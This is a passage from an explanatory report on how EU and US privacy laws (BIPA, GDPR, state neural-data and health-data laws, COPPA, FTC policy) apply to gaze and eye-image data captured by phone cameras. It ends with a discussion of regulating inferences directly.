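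Similar cases have arisen over cameras in vehicles. A Hyundai owner sued over a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road. Bloomberg Law's *Hyundai Defeats Privacy Suit Over Driver Alertness System Data* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the claim because the owner had not alleged that Hyundai could access the data. The Seventh Circuit heard the appeal in February 2026, and its judges questioned the owner's lawyer sceptically, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hyundai Biometric Privacy Case Meets Skeptical Seventh Circuit* (2026). In a settlement that sets no precedent, Lytx, which monitors truck drivers with cameras, agreed to pay $4.25 million over claims that it had collected their biometric identifiers without consent (Bloomberg Law's *Lytx's $4.25 Million Biometric-Privacy Settlement Gets Final Nod* (2025)).

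A suit filed against Apple in July 2026 may be the first directly about eye data on phones. Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone, can check that the owner's eyes are open and looking at the phone. The suit alleges that this check scans the iris and retina without consent (Levine, 2026, *Apple Face ID Lawsuit Claims Secret Eye Scans in Illinois*). The iris claim is hard to judge from outside. Face ID's infrared camera may record some iris texture, but software can tell that an eye is facing the phone without extracting that texture. The retina claim looks weaker, because imaging the back of the eye normally takes specialised equipment. Levine expects Apple to argue that the data never leave the phone, a defence that the Samsung ruling strengthened.

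### Other American laws

Texas and Washington also have biometric laws. People can't sue under them directly, but state enforcement can still be expensive. The Texas attorney general obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 over face recognition.

California's general privacy law defines biometric information more broadly than BIPA does. It includes behavioural characteristics, such as typing rhythm and gait, that a company uses, or intends to use, to establish identity. Gaze patterns would count if a company used them to recognise people. The law also treats inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences or psychological tendencies. Californians can therefore ask a large company to disclose a profile based on their gaze, even if the gaze data are not biometric.

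Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers conclusions about someone's health that a company derives from non-health data, including by machine learning. Companies generally need consent to collect or share such data beyond what a service needs, and people can sue companies that violate the act. It would probably cover an app that inferred memory problems from where its users looked.

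Laws on neural data protect gaze data less than they appear to. By mid-2025, Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut had passed such laws, according to Law360's *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (2025). But the Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) excludes the "downstream physical effects" of neural activity, with pupil dilation and motor activity as examples. Eye movements are motor activity. California excludes information inferred from non-neural data, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute* (2025). Colorado has no such exclusion, but it protects neural data only when a company uses the data for identification. Bills introduced in Illinois and New York in 2026 also exclude non-neural information, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026).

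Federal law gives children under 13 more protection. Apps aimed at them generally need a parent's consent to collect personal information, which includes photographs and videos of the child. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended these rules in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply. The amended rules add iris patterns and face templates to the definition of personal information, and ban keeping children's data indefinitely. The rules don't list gaze positions, but these count as personal information when an app combines them with something that identifies the child, such as an account. The FTC had proposed listing data derived from facial data, which might have included gaze, but dropped this from the final version.

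For adults, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. According to Perkins Coie, the agency's 2023 policy statement counted recordings of a person's characteristic movements as biometric information and warned that collecting such information secretly may be unfair in itself. The FTC could more easily act against an app that promised to delete camera frames but kept them, because breaking that promise is deceptive.

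### Three cases

The table applies the EU and Illinois rules to three situations.

| Situation | European Union | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| App keeps only gaze positions | Personal data; special category if they reveal health, sexuality or politics | Probably outside BIPA |
| App stores eye images on its server | Personal data; special category if the company uses them to identify people | Images outside BIPA; scans made from them may be covered |
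| Bystander in the frame | User usually exempt; company that receives the frame is not | Same protection as users, if a company controls an identifying scan |

European and American law differ most when an app deletes every frame and uploads only gaze positions linked to an account. In the EU, the app's maker needs a legal ground for each purpose, and permission to use the camera is not consent to profiling. To infer depression from the data, the maker needs explicit consent or another Article 9 exception. In Illinois, BIPA probably wouldn't restrict the same inference, because the maker holds no iris scan or face geometry.

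Storing eye images increases an app maker's legal risk under both the GDPR and Illinois law. Under the GDPR, the maker would have to justify keeping the images after estimating the gaze, and would need a separate justification for using them to train a better model. In Illinois, the risk begins when the company runs software on the images. It couldn't use Samsung's defence, because the images are on its own server. It could argue that an iris 93 pixels wide is too blurred to identify anyone, but that argument will weaken as front cameras improve.

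Whether the GDPR protects bystanders in the EU depends first on its household exemption, which covers people acting for purely personal purposes. Someone who scrolls by eye on a train is probably exempt, particularly if the phone deletes each frame immediately. But in *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice refused to apply the exemption to a man whose home security camera continuously recorded the public street. For the same reason, the exemption might not cover someone whose phone stored video of other passengers for weeks.

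The exemption covers the user but not a company that receives the frames. Since such a company can't get consent from everyone in a carriage, it would probably claim a legitimate interest, which applies only if the processing is necessary. Gaze estimation doesn't need bystanders' faces, so necessity would be hard to show. If the frames never leave the phone, it is less clear whether the company has any duties. The Court ruled in a 2018 case about Jehovah's Witnesses that an organisation can be responsible for processing without having access to the data, but the organisation in that case had encouraged and coordinated the collection, which is more involvement than selling an app.

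In Illinois, the *Zellmer* ruling gives bystanders the same rights as users, but the Samsung ruling, which specifically mentions passers-by, removes most of the value of those rights when the data stay on the phone. Two pending disputes may test what happens when the data reach a company. One concerns Google's Nest cameras, which allegedly store faceprints of people who walk past (Levine, 2026, *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*). The other concerns Meta's smart glasses and includes a proposed class of people recorded without knowing it (Law360, *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*).

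### Should the law regulate inferences directly?

Supporters of regulating inferences argue that people are harmed by what a company concludes about them, whichever sensor it used. Montana's law protects brain signals recorded by a headband but not eye movements recorded by a phone, even if both lead to the same conclusion about attention. A law based on types of data also goes out of date, because when lawmakers add gaze to the list, companies can switch to typing rhythm or to calendar entries, which can reveal a diagnosis.

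The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" in 2019. Under it, a company making high-risk inferences would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is reliable. Most personality predictions from gaze would have difficulty meeting the reliability requirement.

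The main practical objection to regulating inferences is that they are hard to detect. A regulator can check whether an app uploads camera frames, but a neural network that chooses adverts may respond to signs of depression without anyone having created a label for it. The scope of such a law is also unclear. If it covered all data that might reveal something about health, it would cover nearly everything a phone records, and users would probably face so many consent requests that they would stop reading them.

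Regulating inferences could also block useful ones, such as tests for fatigue or autism, unless the law made exceptions like those in the AI Act. Requiring accurate inferences might encourage companies to collect more data, because more data usually improve predictions. Rules on inferences also wouldn't address stolen pictures, which can harm people even if the company that lost them never inferred anything.

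These objections are strongest against a general rule covering all inferences. They are weaker when an employer, insurer or school uses an inference to make a decision about someone, because the decision leaves records a regulator can examine and gives the person something to challenge. In advertising, the inference may never appear outside the model, so limits on collecting and keeping the data are easier to enforce than limits on inferences.
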